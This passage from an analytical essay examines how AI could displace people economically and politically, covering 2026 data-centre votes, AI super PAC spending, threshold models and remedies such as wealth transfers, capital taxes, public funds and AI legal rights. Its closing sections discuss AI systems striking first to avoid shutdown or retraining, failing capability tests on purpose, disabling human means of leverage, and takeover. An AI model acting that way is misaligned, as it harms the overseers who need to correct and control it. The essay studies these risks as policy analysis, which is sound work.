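Other officials followed. Within a week, the city council of Edmond, Oklahoma, voted 5–0 to extend its own pause until June 2027 (Greenwood, 2026, *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash*). Technology stocks fell because investors feared the votes would slow construction (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026, *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*).

About 80% of voters in Trenton, Ohio, supported one of the measures, a ban on data centres that need more than 25 megawatts of power. The developer Prologis was already building one planned to use 250 megawatts, and it sued the city nine days after the election. Prologis argues that its permits gave it rights the city can't take away (Giella, 2026, *New zoning laws threaten data center construction across US*). A win for Prologis would limit what voters can undo once construction has started, though it wouldn't prove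 that voters had lost their influence, since courts protected existing permits long before AI.

The industry's campaign money is harder to assess. Much of it went through super PACs, groups that can spend unlimited sums on American elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 seats in Congress. Leading the Future, which wants light regulation, spent $4.8 million supporting a Republican Senate candidate whose opponent called her "Data Center Darline". She lost, although this was the group's largest expenditure of the general election.

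Democrats won almost everywhere, so that defeat doesn't show that money has little influence. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thinks AI did not decide most people's votes outside some local contests. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* partly attributes the Democratic victories to voters' anxiety about AI and technology. Even if that is right, we can't tell how the South Carolina candidate would have done in a better year for Republicans.

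The AI companies were also on both sides. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic and wants stronger safeguards, spent about $15 million supporting Alex Bores, the co-author of a New York AI law, in a Democratic primary in June. Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million against him. Bores lost despite Public First's larger spending, but the winner had also campaigned on AI safety.

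Win rates are a poor measure of what the money achieved. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that the main cryptocurrency super PAC won all 74 races where its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Backing likely winners can still buy loyalty, and fear of a super PAC can sway politicians who never face its adverts. White thinks the losses have made politicians less afraid of these groups. Hashim similarly expects Congress to pass stricter AI laws, although President Trump would have to sign them.

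The elections are good evidence that votes can obstruct AI companies today. They are weaker evidence about a future in which people have lost most of their economic share, because AI companies currently still need land, electricity and permits from particular towns. Goldman Sachs warned that short-term pauses could affect about 45% of planned growth in American data centre capacity, and Elon Musk said data centres in space looked appealing. If companies could easily build elsewhere, a town's vote would protect the town but hardly affect AI.

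### Gradual decline or sudden loss

Economic share changes smoothly under a constant growth advantage, but legal authority usually doesn't, because a law either passes or fails and an army either obeys or refuses.

Suppose a government wants to cancel an election, and the order fails if more than 10% of the police and military posts needed to enforce it are empty. If a fifth of its forces refuse, the order fails. Now suppose machines that never refuse gradually take over the posts, while a fifth of the remaining people would still refuse. With 40% of posts automated, 12% are empty and the order still fails. At 50%, only 10% are empty and it succeeds. Automation could therefore rise for years without any visible effect on elections, and then a small further increase would remove the protection that refusals provided. If half of the people would refuse, the government would have to automate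 80% of the posts.

Losses of this kind can be hard to reverse. In a model described by Princeton University, resource-rich regions end up with either a diverse economy and strong institutions or neither. A shock such as a fall in commodity prices can push a region from the good outcome to the bad one, and it may stay there even after conditions improve. The model isn't about AI, but a government that no longer needed its citizens' cooperation might be similarly hard to bring back under their control.

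Resistance also has thresholds, because people may join only once enough others have. Jedlička cites the sociologist Mark Granovetter, who imagined 100 people in a square. One will riot alone, another will join once one person is rioting, another once two are, and so on, so all 100 end up rioting. If the person who would have joined after one rioter instead waits for two, only the first person riots. Two societies with almost identical opinions could therefore react very differently to AI, and a survey beforehand would not show which one was about to revolt.

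Everyday economic influence will probably decline gradually, since firms and households hand over decisions a few at a time. Formal political power is more likely to long outlast the economic share that once supported it, as the House of Lords' veto did, and then fail quickly in a crisis. The timing of such a crisis is very hard to predict. People might still have full voting rights shortly before it, so those rights would be poor evidence that their influence was secure.

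## Which interventions would stop displacement and which would delay it

While people's votes still count, they can use them to change how economic shares move. Whether a measure would stop displacement or only delay it depends mostly on which quantity it changes.

| Quantity | Example of a measure | What happens to people's share |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the advantage | Limits on how fast AI expands | It falls more slowly, unless the advantage reaches zero |
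| Persistence | Access to good AI for everyone | It stops falling once others have caught up |
| Reinvestment | A yearly transfer from the faster party | It settles at a level that depends on the transfer |
| Rivalry over resources | Land and energy reserved for people | It may keep falling, but people keep what they need |
| Starting shares | A one-off levy on wealth | It jumps and then resumes its fall |
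| Link from share to influence | Offices that only people may hold | It keeps falling, but people keep some authority |

### How a yearly transfer holds shares steady

Suppose the owners of AI have a growth advantage s over everyone else. Each year, the advantage lowers everyone else's share by s × share × (1 − share). Now suppose a fraction m of the owners' holdings passes to everyone else each year. The owners hold 1 − share of the total, so the transfer raises everyone else's share by m × (1 − share). The gain and the loss are equal when s × share = m, so:

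long-run share of the slower party = m / s

If the owners have an advantage of 5% a year, a transfer of 1% a year eventually brings everyone else's share of the total to 20%, and a transfer of 4% brings it to 80%, whether it starts higher or lower. If the transfer is at least as large as the advantage, displacement reverses and the owners' share shrinks towards zero.

The table shows everyone else's share if they start with 90% and the owners' advantage is 5% a year.

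| Yearly transfer | After 50 years | After 100 years | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 6% | 0% |
| 1% | 59% | 29% | 20% |
| 2.5% | 77% | 62% | 50% |
| 4% | 88% | 85% | 80% |
| 5% | 92% | 93% | approaches 100% |

These results assume people save all they receive. If they spend it all, the transfer only slows the owners' growth, and the advantage drops from s to s − m. A 4% transfer then cuts a 5% advantage to 1%, so displacement takes five times as long but still happens. If people save half of each transfer, the 1% transfer holds their share at 11% and the 4% transfer holds it at 67%.

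People who saved nothing would still receive a yearly income equal to 4% of the owners' holdings. But they would own almost nothing, and the income would last only as long as somebody made the owners pay.

### What a one-off transfer or a pause buys

A one-off transfer raises the slower-growing party's log-odds, but the other party's growth advantage, s, gradually cancels the gain. The transfer delays displacement by the increase in log-odds divided by s.

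If everyone else holds 10% and receives a one-off transfer of a fifth of the owners' holdings, their share rises to 28% and their log-odds rise by 1.25. With the owners' advantage at 5% a year, that share falls back to 10% after 25 years. If people spend the transfer, it delays the decline by only about four and a half years. An annual transfer of 1% of the owners' holdings, also starting from 10%, would raise everyone else's share to 20% and keep it there.

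A pause in which neither side gains on the other delays displacement by exactly the length of the pause. With an advantage of 5% a year, people's share takes 88 years to fall from 90% to 10%, and a two-year pause extends that to 90 years. The delay is shorter if developers keep improving their systems in private during the pause and release everything afterwards. A pause is therefore most useful if people use it to put a permanent measure in place.

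### When the advantage keeps rising

A fixed transfer protects people less if the advantage grows. A transfer of 4% a year holds people's share at 80% when the advantage is 5%, at 40% when it is 10%, and at 8% when it is 50%. If the advantage grew by 2% of itself each year, it would double about every 35 years, and the share the transfer could sustain would halve over the same period.

One solution is to set the transfer as a fraction of the owners' extra growth. If the government takes 40% of the amount by which the owners' growth exceeds everyone else's, it transfers 0.4 × s of the owners' holdings. Everyone else's share settles at 40%, whether the advantage is 5% or 50%. The government doesn't have to forecast s, which nobody has managed to measure. But it has to value the owners' holdings every year, and much of the growth may be in private companies, which are hard to value because their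 shares rarely change hands.

### Taxes on capital and AI profits

Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel conclude that a global and highly progressive tax on capital, or at least on capital income, is essentially the only way to stop inequality from becoming extreme after full automation. They assume that the rich do not become far more generous than they have ever been, and that no wars or other shocks reset fortunes. Their claim is too strong if something else can reduce the growth advantage, but a yearly capital tax is the most direct way to supply m.

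*Billionaire Taxation and Wealth Redistribution* (2025) compares the often-discussed 2% tax on billionaires with Piketty's proposed wealth tax, whose rates run from 0% to 90%. If billionaires' wealth grew 5 points a year faster than everyone else's, a 2% tax would hold everyone else's share of total wealth at 40%, provided they saved the proceeds. A fortune with that advantage stops growing faster than other people's wealth once its tax rate reaches 5%, so a tax whose rates rise with wealth needs high rates only for the largest fortunes.

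The usual objection to taxing capital is that it discourages investment and so lowers wages. *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Albrecht, 2026) tries to separate the question of who really pays such a tax from other questions in the debate about Trammell and Patel's essay. The objection is weaker when machines replace workers completely, because adding machines then no longer raises wages.

Korinek and Lockwood's *Public Finance in the Age of AI* sets out the most detailed tax plan for an AI economy. For the first stage, when labour matters less and less but people still do the consuming, they recommend relying mainly on consumption taxes, which don't discourage saving. They prove that a constant consumption tax is equivalent to a tax on wages plus a one-off tax on existing wealth. A 25% consumption tax, for example, works like a 20% levy on both. Such a tax can pay for public services, but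 it doesn't tax reinvested profits, so by itself it can't hold shares steady against a lasting advantage.

In the second stage, AI systems own all the capital and spend money on their own purposes, and a consumption tax can't cover that spending. Korinek and Lockwood treat taxing these systems as a harvesting problem, since a heavier tax gives people more now but leaves less capital to grow. In the simplest version, the best tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4% a year. It rises to about 11% in an example where capital grows quickly and people prefer steadier consumption, because people who expect to be much richer later have less reason to wait.

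A 4% tax would not preserve human ownership in this model, although it looks large enough to hold people at 80% against a 5% advantage. People spend all the revenue, and the AI systems keep the capital. If that capital would grow by 20% a year without the tax, after the systems' own spending, people's consumption would grow by about 15% a year with it. People would be extremely well off but own nothing, because Korinek and Lockwood chose the rate to maximize human consumption rather than to preserve human ownership.

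One proposal is to tax rents much more heavily. A rent is a return above what was needed to attract the investment. If AI companies earned 12% a year when 7% would have been enough, taxing away the other 5 percentage points would remove that part of their growth advantage without discouraging investment. But rents are hard to tell from rewards for taking risks, since an AI company that earns 12% may be one of many that could have failed.

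Owners can also avoid a tax by relocating abroad. If 10% of their wealth escapes a 4% yearly tax, that part grows 4 percentage points a year faster than the rest and makes up half of their wealth after 55 years. A permanent loophole therefore turns a measure that would have stopped displacement into one that delays it. Taxing AI services where customers use them closes part of the loophole, because customers are harder to move than data centres. But such a tax doesn't cover AI systems that work mainly for their owners or for each other.

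In November 2026, California voters rejected a one-time 5% tax on most of billionaires' wealth, including their stakes in companies (Kaplow, 2026, *California voters defeat billionaire tax proposal that divided Democrats*). If that wealth had a growth advantage of 5% a year and the state spent the money, the tax would have undone about one year of the advantage. Opponents warned that it would drive the wealthy out of the state.

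Billionaires spent $378 million against California's proposed wealth tax, and its opponents outspent its supporters by more than ten to one (Hwang, 2026, *Billionaires spent $378 million to kill California's wealth tax. It worked*). The tax would have raised $378 million from only $7.6 billion of wealth. Voters also passed a rival measure that billionaires had put on the ballot, which creates a new obstacle to future wealth taxes (Yu, Hwang and Kuang, 2026, *California billionaires faced down a tax and won new protections*). Such a tax is now much harder to enact, according to ABC News (2026, *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback*).

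The warning about relocation may have convinced voters on its merits, so the result doesn't prove that money decided the vote. *Tax the rich — sometimes. California voters sent mixed signals with ballot measures* (Hwang, Yu and Kuang, 2026) reports that the same voters approved a tax on high incomes. An annual tax can do more against displacement than a single levy, but an income tax misses gains on shares that owners never sell. The episode also suggests that people should set up transfers early, because the faster party can spend more on opposing them as its share grows.

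### Public funds and universal ownership

The public could own part of the AI companies instead of taxing their owners every year. If a public fund holds 30% of all AI companies and reinvests everything it earns, its holdings grow as fast as the companies do, so it keeps its 30% even if s rises.

Korinek and Lockwood discuss several ways to give the public a share of the returns from AI. Governments could build up sovereign wealth funds, AI companies could promise to share exceptional profits, or every citizen could receive a stake in AI companies, which they call Universal Basic Capital. Ownership also works as insurance, because the returns are modest if AI disappoints but rise if it takes over most of the economy, just as wages and the taxes on them disappear.

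These funds can still lose share by paying out too much. If a fund pays out 3% of its value each year while private owners spend only 0.5%, its share falls from 30% to 11% in 50 years. A yearly tax could replace what the fund pays out. A household that sells its stake to pay rent loses its protection immediately, which is a reason to prefer stakes that people can't sell.

A public fund, like an index fund, works only if it can buy shares in the companies that grow fastest. Trammell and Patel point out that the sultan of Oman can invest directly in the AI company xAI, while an ordinary American can't do so through a retirement account. They expect the trend towards private ownership to continue, perhaps indefinitely. A government could require every large AI company to issue shares to a public fund, but companies might move elsewhere, just as they might to avoid a tax.

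*Dos Capital*, a reply to Trammell and Patel, doubts that property rights would survive superintelligence, and finds it especially odd that an essay calling for aggressive wealth taxes assumes they would. The objection is serious if AI systems act for themselves and can ignore courts. It is much weaker while people still run the companies and the courts, and broad ownership is then probably the most durable of these measures. Patel, introducing their essay, says they see no obvious solution.

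### Spreading access to AI

Shortening the advantage limits displacement without requiring a transfer to offset it. Suppose firms that use AI start with half of an industry and grow 5% a year faster than the rest. If the others take 20 years to catch up, the AI users' share levels off at 73%. If cheap models and training cut that to five years, it levels off at 56%.

Diffusion of AI can stop firms and countries that use it well from displacing those that don't, but it can't stop AI from displacing people, because a human worker can't copy the speed of an AI system. Wider access could even increase the share of all work that AI does. Copying a model also doesn't give anyone the chips and capital to use it as much as the leaders do.

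How people use AI matters too. *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) models creative work in which some people use AI as a complement, asking it for suggestions but producing most of the work themselves, while others use it as a substitute and let it produce nearly everything.

In each generation, people try to copy the most skilled person in their group. Most fall short, but a few do better, and the next generation copies them. AI reduces the average error, but it also narrows the spread of people's results, so fewer surpass the person they copied. In one of Zhong and colleagues' examples, using AI as a complement cuts the average error by 20% and the spread by 5%, while using it as a substitute cuts both by half. The table applies those cuts to a group of 1,000 people with an average error of 5 points and a spread of 1 point before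 AI.

| Use of AI | Average person, compared with their model | Best person, compared with their model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.4 points worse | 2.5 points better |
| As a complement | 3.5 points worse | 3.1 points better |
| As a substitute | 2.2 points worse | 1.2 points better |

Individuals therefore do best by letting AI do the work, but a group improves fastest when its members do the work themselves with AI's help. In Zhong and colleagues' simulations, the group that works with AI's help at first falls behind the group that lets AI do the work, then overtakes it after 18 generations of learning.

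When people can learn habits from anyone, using AI as a substitute becomes dominant, because people copy whoever is doing better now. Selection between groups can reverse this. If people learn mostly from their own group, groups that use AI as a complement have time to pull ahead, and others then copy them. In repeated simulations, this happened reliably only when people learned within their own group more than about 90% of the time.

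That condition is hard to meet when workers can watch each other online. Zhong and colleagues also acknowledge that the model lacks strong empirical support, and that newer AI might restore the missing variety. If AI supplied the new ideas too, groups that relied on people would lose their long-run advantage, and the same competition between groups would favour replacing people with AI.

### Reserving work and resources for people

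Governments could require a human to hold certain posts, such as judge or military commander. Human influence would then not depend only on how much people own, because human judges can keep their authority even if people own very little. But an AI adviser could make the decisions in practice, and countries or firms that automate the same posts might work faster.

Reserved posts would also preserve human skills, and some firms may have their own reasons to do that. *Adopting AI Technologies without Traps* (Yang, Mudireddy and colleagues, 2026) models a firm whose senior staff produce 30 units per period with AI, whether or not it has junior staff. Juniors cost 3 units per period and hiring costs 2, but there is a 7% chance each period that the seniors leave, and only trained juniors can replace them. The most profitable policy is to hire juniors and have them work without AI while they learn.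 Once AI can do the seniors' work alone, the firm no longer has this reason to train juniors, and only a rule would keep people in the posts.

Under the coexistence condition, the weaker party survives only if niche overlap is low enough, and reserving land, water or electricity for people reduces that overlap. A fixed reserve protects people's living standards but not their share of the resource. If people keep the same amount of electricity while total supply grows tenfold, their share falls to a tenth of what it was. A reserve set as a percentage of supply would also preserve their share, but the owners of AI would have much more reason to oppose it.

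People can also reserve their own spending for other people. In a trading game by Yang and colleagues, two people, Ann and Ben, share an economy with one AI. There is a single unit of money, which its holder can spend. Ann gets 100 units of benefit if she buys from the AI but only 5 if she buys from Ben. Ben gets 80 from the AI and 100 from Ann. The AI gets 1,000 by using the money for its own work and only 30 by hiring a person, so money that reaches the AI never comes back.

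If Ann buys from the AI, she gets 100 once. If she buys from Ben, he spends the money with her, and she can buy from him again two rounds later. Her total benefit is:

5 / (1 − γ²)

Here γ is how much she values a benefit in the next round compared with the same benefit now. The total is greater than 100 if γ is above about 0.975, so she does better by never buying from the AI if she discounts each round by less than about 2.5%. That lets her discount the future by up to about 26% a year if a round lasts a month, but only about 2.5% a year if it lasts a year. Even if she doesn't discount at all, she needs 41 rounds to get more than 100.

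The result depends heavily on there being only two people, because Ann can be sure her money will return and a shopper in a city of a million can't. Even a perfectly patient Ann would need at least a 95% chance of the money returning each time to justify buying from Ben. Everyone might gain if everyone bought from people, but each shopper would do better by using the AI while the others didn't. A community would probably need a tariff or a binding agreement to keep its members buying from each other. The community would also give up most of what AI can offer, and the AI economy outside it could keep growing.

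### Giving AI systems legal rights

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) proposes that AI systems as capable as people should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, in order to prevent violent conflict. Under current law, a company can shut down or retrain an AI system whose goals differ from the company's. A capable system therefore has a reason to strike first, and people who foresee this have a reason to strike before it does.

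A treaty in which both sides promised never to destroy each other wouldn't be credible, because a side that had been destroyed couldn't enforce it. Small contracts are easier to enforce. In Salib and Goldstein's example, a side that attacks a peaceful opponent gets a payoff of 5,000 and ends the game, while each round of trade gives both sides 3. After 1,667 rounds, each side has gained more from trading than it would have from attacking.

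This calculation leaves out discounting, which Salib and Goldstein expect would only increase the number of rounds required. But if a side discounts each successive round by more than 0.06%, the total value of trade never reaches 5,000. With daily rounds, that limit is about 20% a year, and most investors discount the future by less than that. With weekly rounds, it is about 3% a year. The payoffs are only illustrative, but with discounting, peace depends on how often the sides trade as well as how much each trade is worth.

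The case for these rights weakens as people's work loses its value. Salib and Goldstein think comparative advantage could keep trade worthwhile for a long time. Like Noah Smith, they make an exception for AI systems that are short of energy, which would gain by seizing the power supply. They also accept that the rights provide no safety once people have nothing to offer, which is consistent with Mohseni's bargaining model.

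Giving AI systems rights could speed up displacement even when it keeps the peace. In an online discussion of *AI Rights for Human Safety*, a reader asked whether capable AI systems with property rights would soon own everything. A co-author replied that this depends on whether people keep an advantage at producing something. But people can go on trading profitably while their share of wealth shrinks, because AI systems that can own property can reinvest their earnings. With a growth advantage of 20% a year, AI systems that started with 1% of all wealth would own half of it in 23 years.

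Salib and Goldstein would attach conditions to the rights. The law could recognise an AI system's property only while the system refrained from using it to become more dangerous. They would also deny AI systems any right to copy or improve themselves freely, or to keep their activities private. They point out that foreign companies already own property without a vote. A government could let AI systems do the same and tax their property each year, which would supply the transfer that the rights alone lack. A system with property also has something to lose by breaking the law, but the tax must leave it better off paying than fighting.

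Salib and Goldstein argue that, in the worst case, AI rights delay a conflict that would otherwise have happened immediately. They add that the delay could harm people, because an AI system might use its property to become too powerful for people to defeat. Whether a delay helps people therefore depends on which side gains more from it.

### International limits on competition

A country that taxes AI heavily or reserves work for people may grow more slowly than one that doesn't. International agreements could remove this disadvantage by setting a minimum tax on AI capital or a common limit on how quickly countries build data centres. Such agreements would make the other measures easier to keep, though they wouldn't by themselves determine who owns AI within each country.

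Such agreements are vulnerable to countries that stay out. Suppose the members produce 90% of world output and the outsiders grow 2 percentage points a year faster. The outsiders would produce half of world output after 110 years, or after 22 years if they grew 10 points faster. Members could slow the outsiders' growth by refusing to sell them advanced chips.

More effective enforcement gives the enforcer more power. A small group of countries or companies that could switch off everyone else's AI could use that power to protect the public or to enrich itself. Mohseni therefore recommends judging proposals to control computing by who benefits as well as by how safe they are.

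### Acting while people still have leverage

Every continuing measure needs someone to enforce it for as long as the growth advantage lasts. If AI systems eventually became more capable than any human police force or court, people would need AI systems that enforced the rules or AI systems that followed them voluntarily. Mohseni concludes that binding laws only shift the problem to the enforcer, whom people then have to trust.

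Mohseni therefore advises people to use their leverage while they have it. The most urgent step is to build ways to commit AI systems to future terms while people can still stop development. This could mean setting up public funds before they become expensive, or putting the right to tax AI capital into constitutions. These measures would make it harder for human owners to change the terms later, but they would not bind an AI system that could overpower the state.

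To know how much time is left, governments would have to track AI's dependence on people as well as its capability. Mohseni also warns against a rule that stops development whenever tests show high capability, since capable systems would then have a reason to fail the tests. Other recommendations are to draw monitors from outside the AI population and to keep penalties high enough that misaligned systems don't spread.

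Mohseni also recommends keeping the ability to make AI worse off if bargaining fails. In the bargaining model, this is the only leverage people have over an AI that neither needs them nor cares about them. If people need 10% of all resources to live as well as they did before AI, they must be able to destroy more than 10% of what such an AI could produce. Salib and Goldstein mention an extreme version in which an automatic system would destroy valuable resources if AI took over.

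A threat to destroy AI output could be triggered by accident, and it would give AI systems a reason to disable the means of carrying it out. The threat also weakens as AI output grows. If people can destroy a fixed amount of output, and that amount is 40% of what AI produces today, it falls to 10% after AI's output has doubled twice. With output doubling every five years, people would have ten years to replace the threat with something better.
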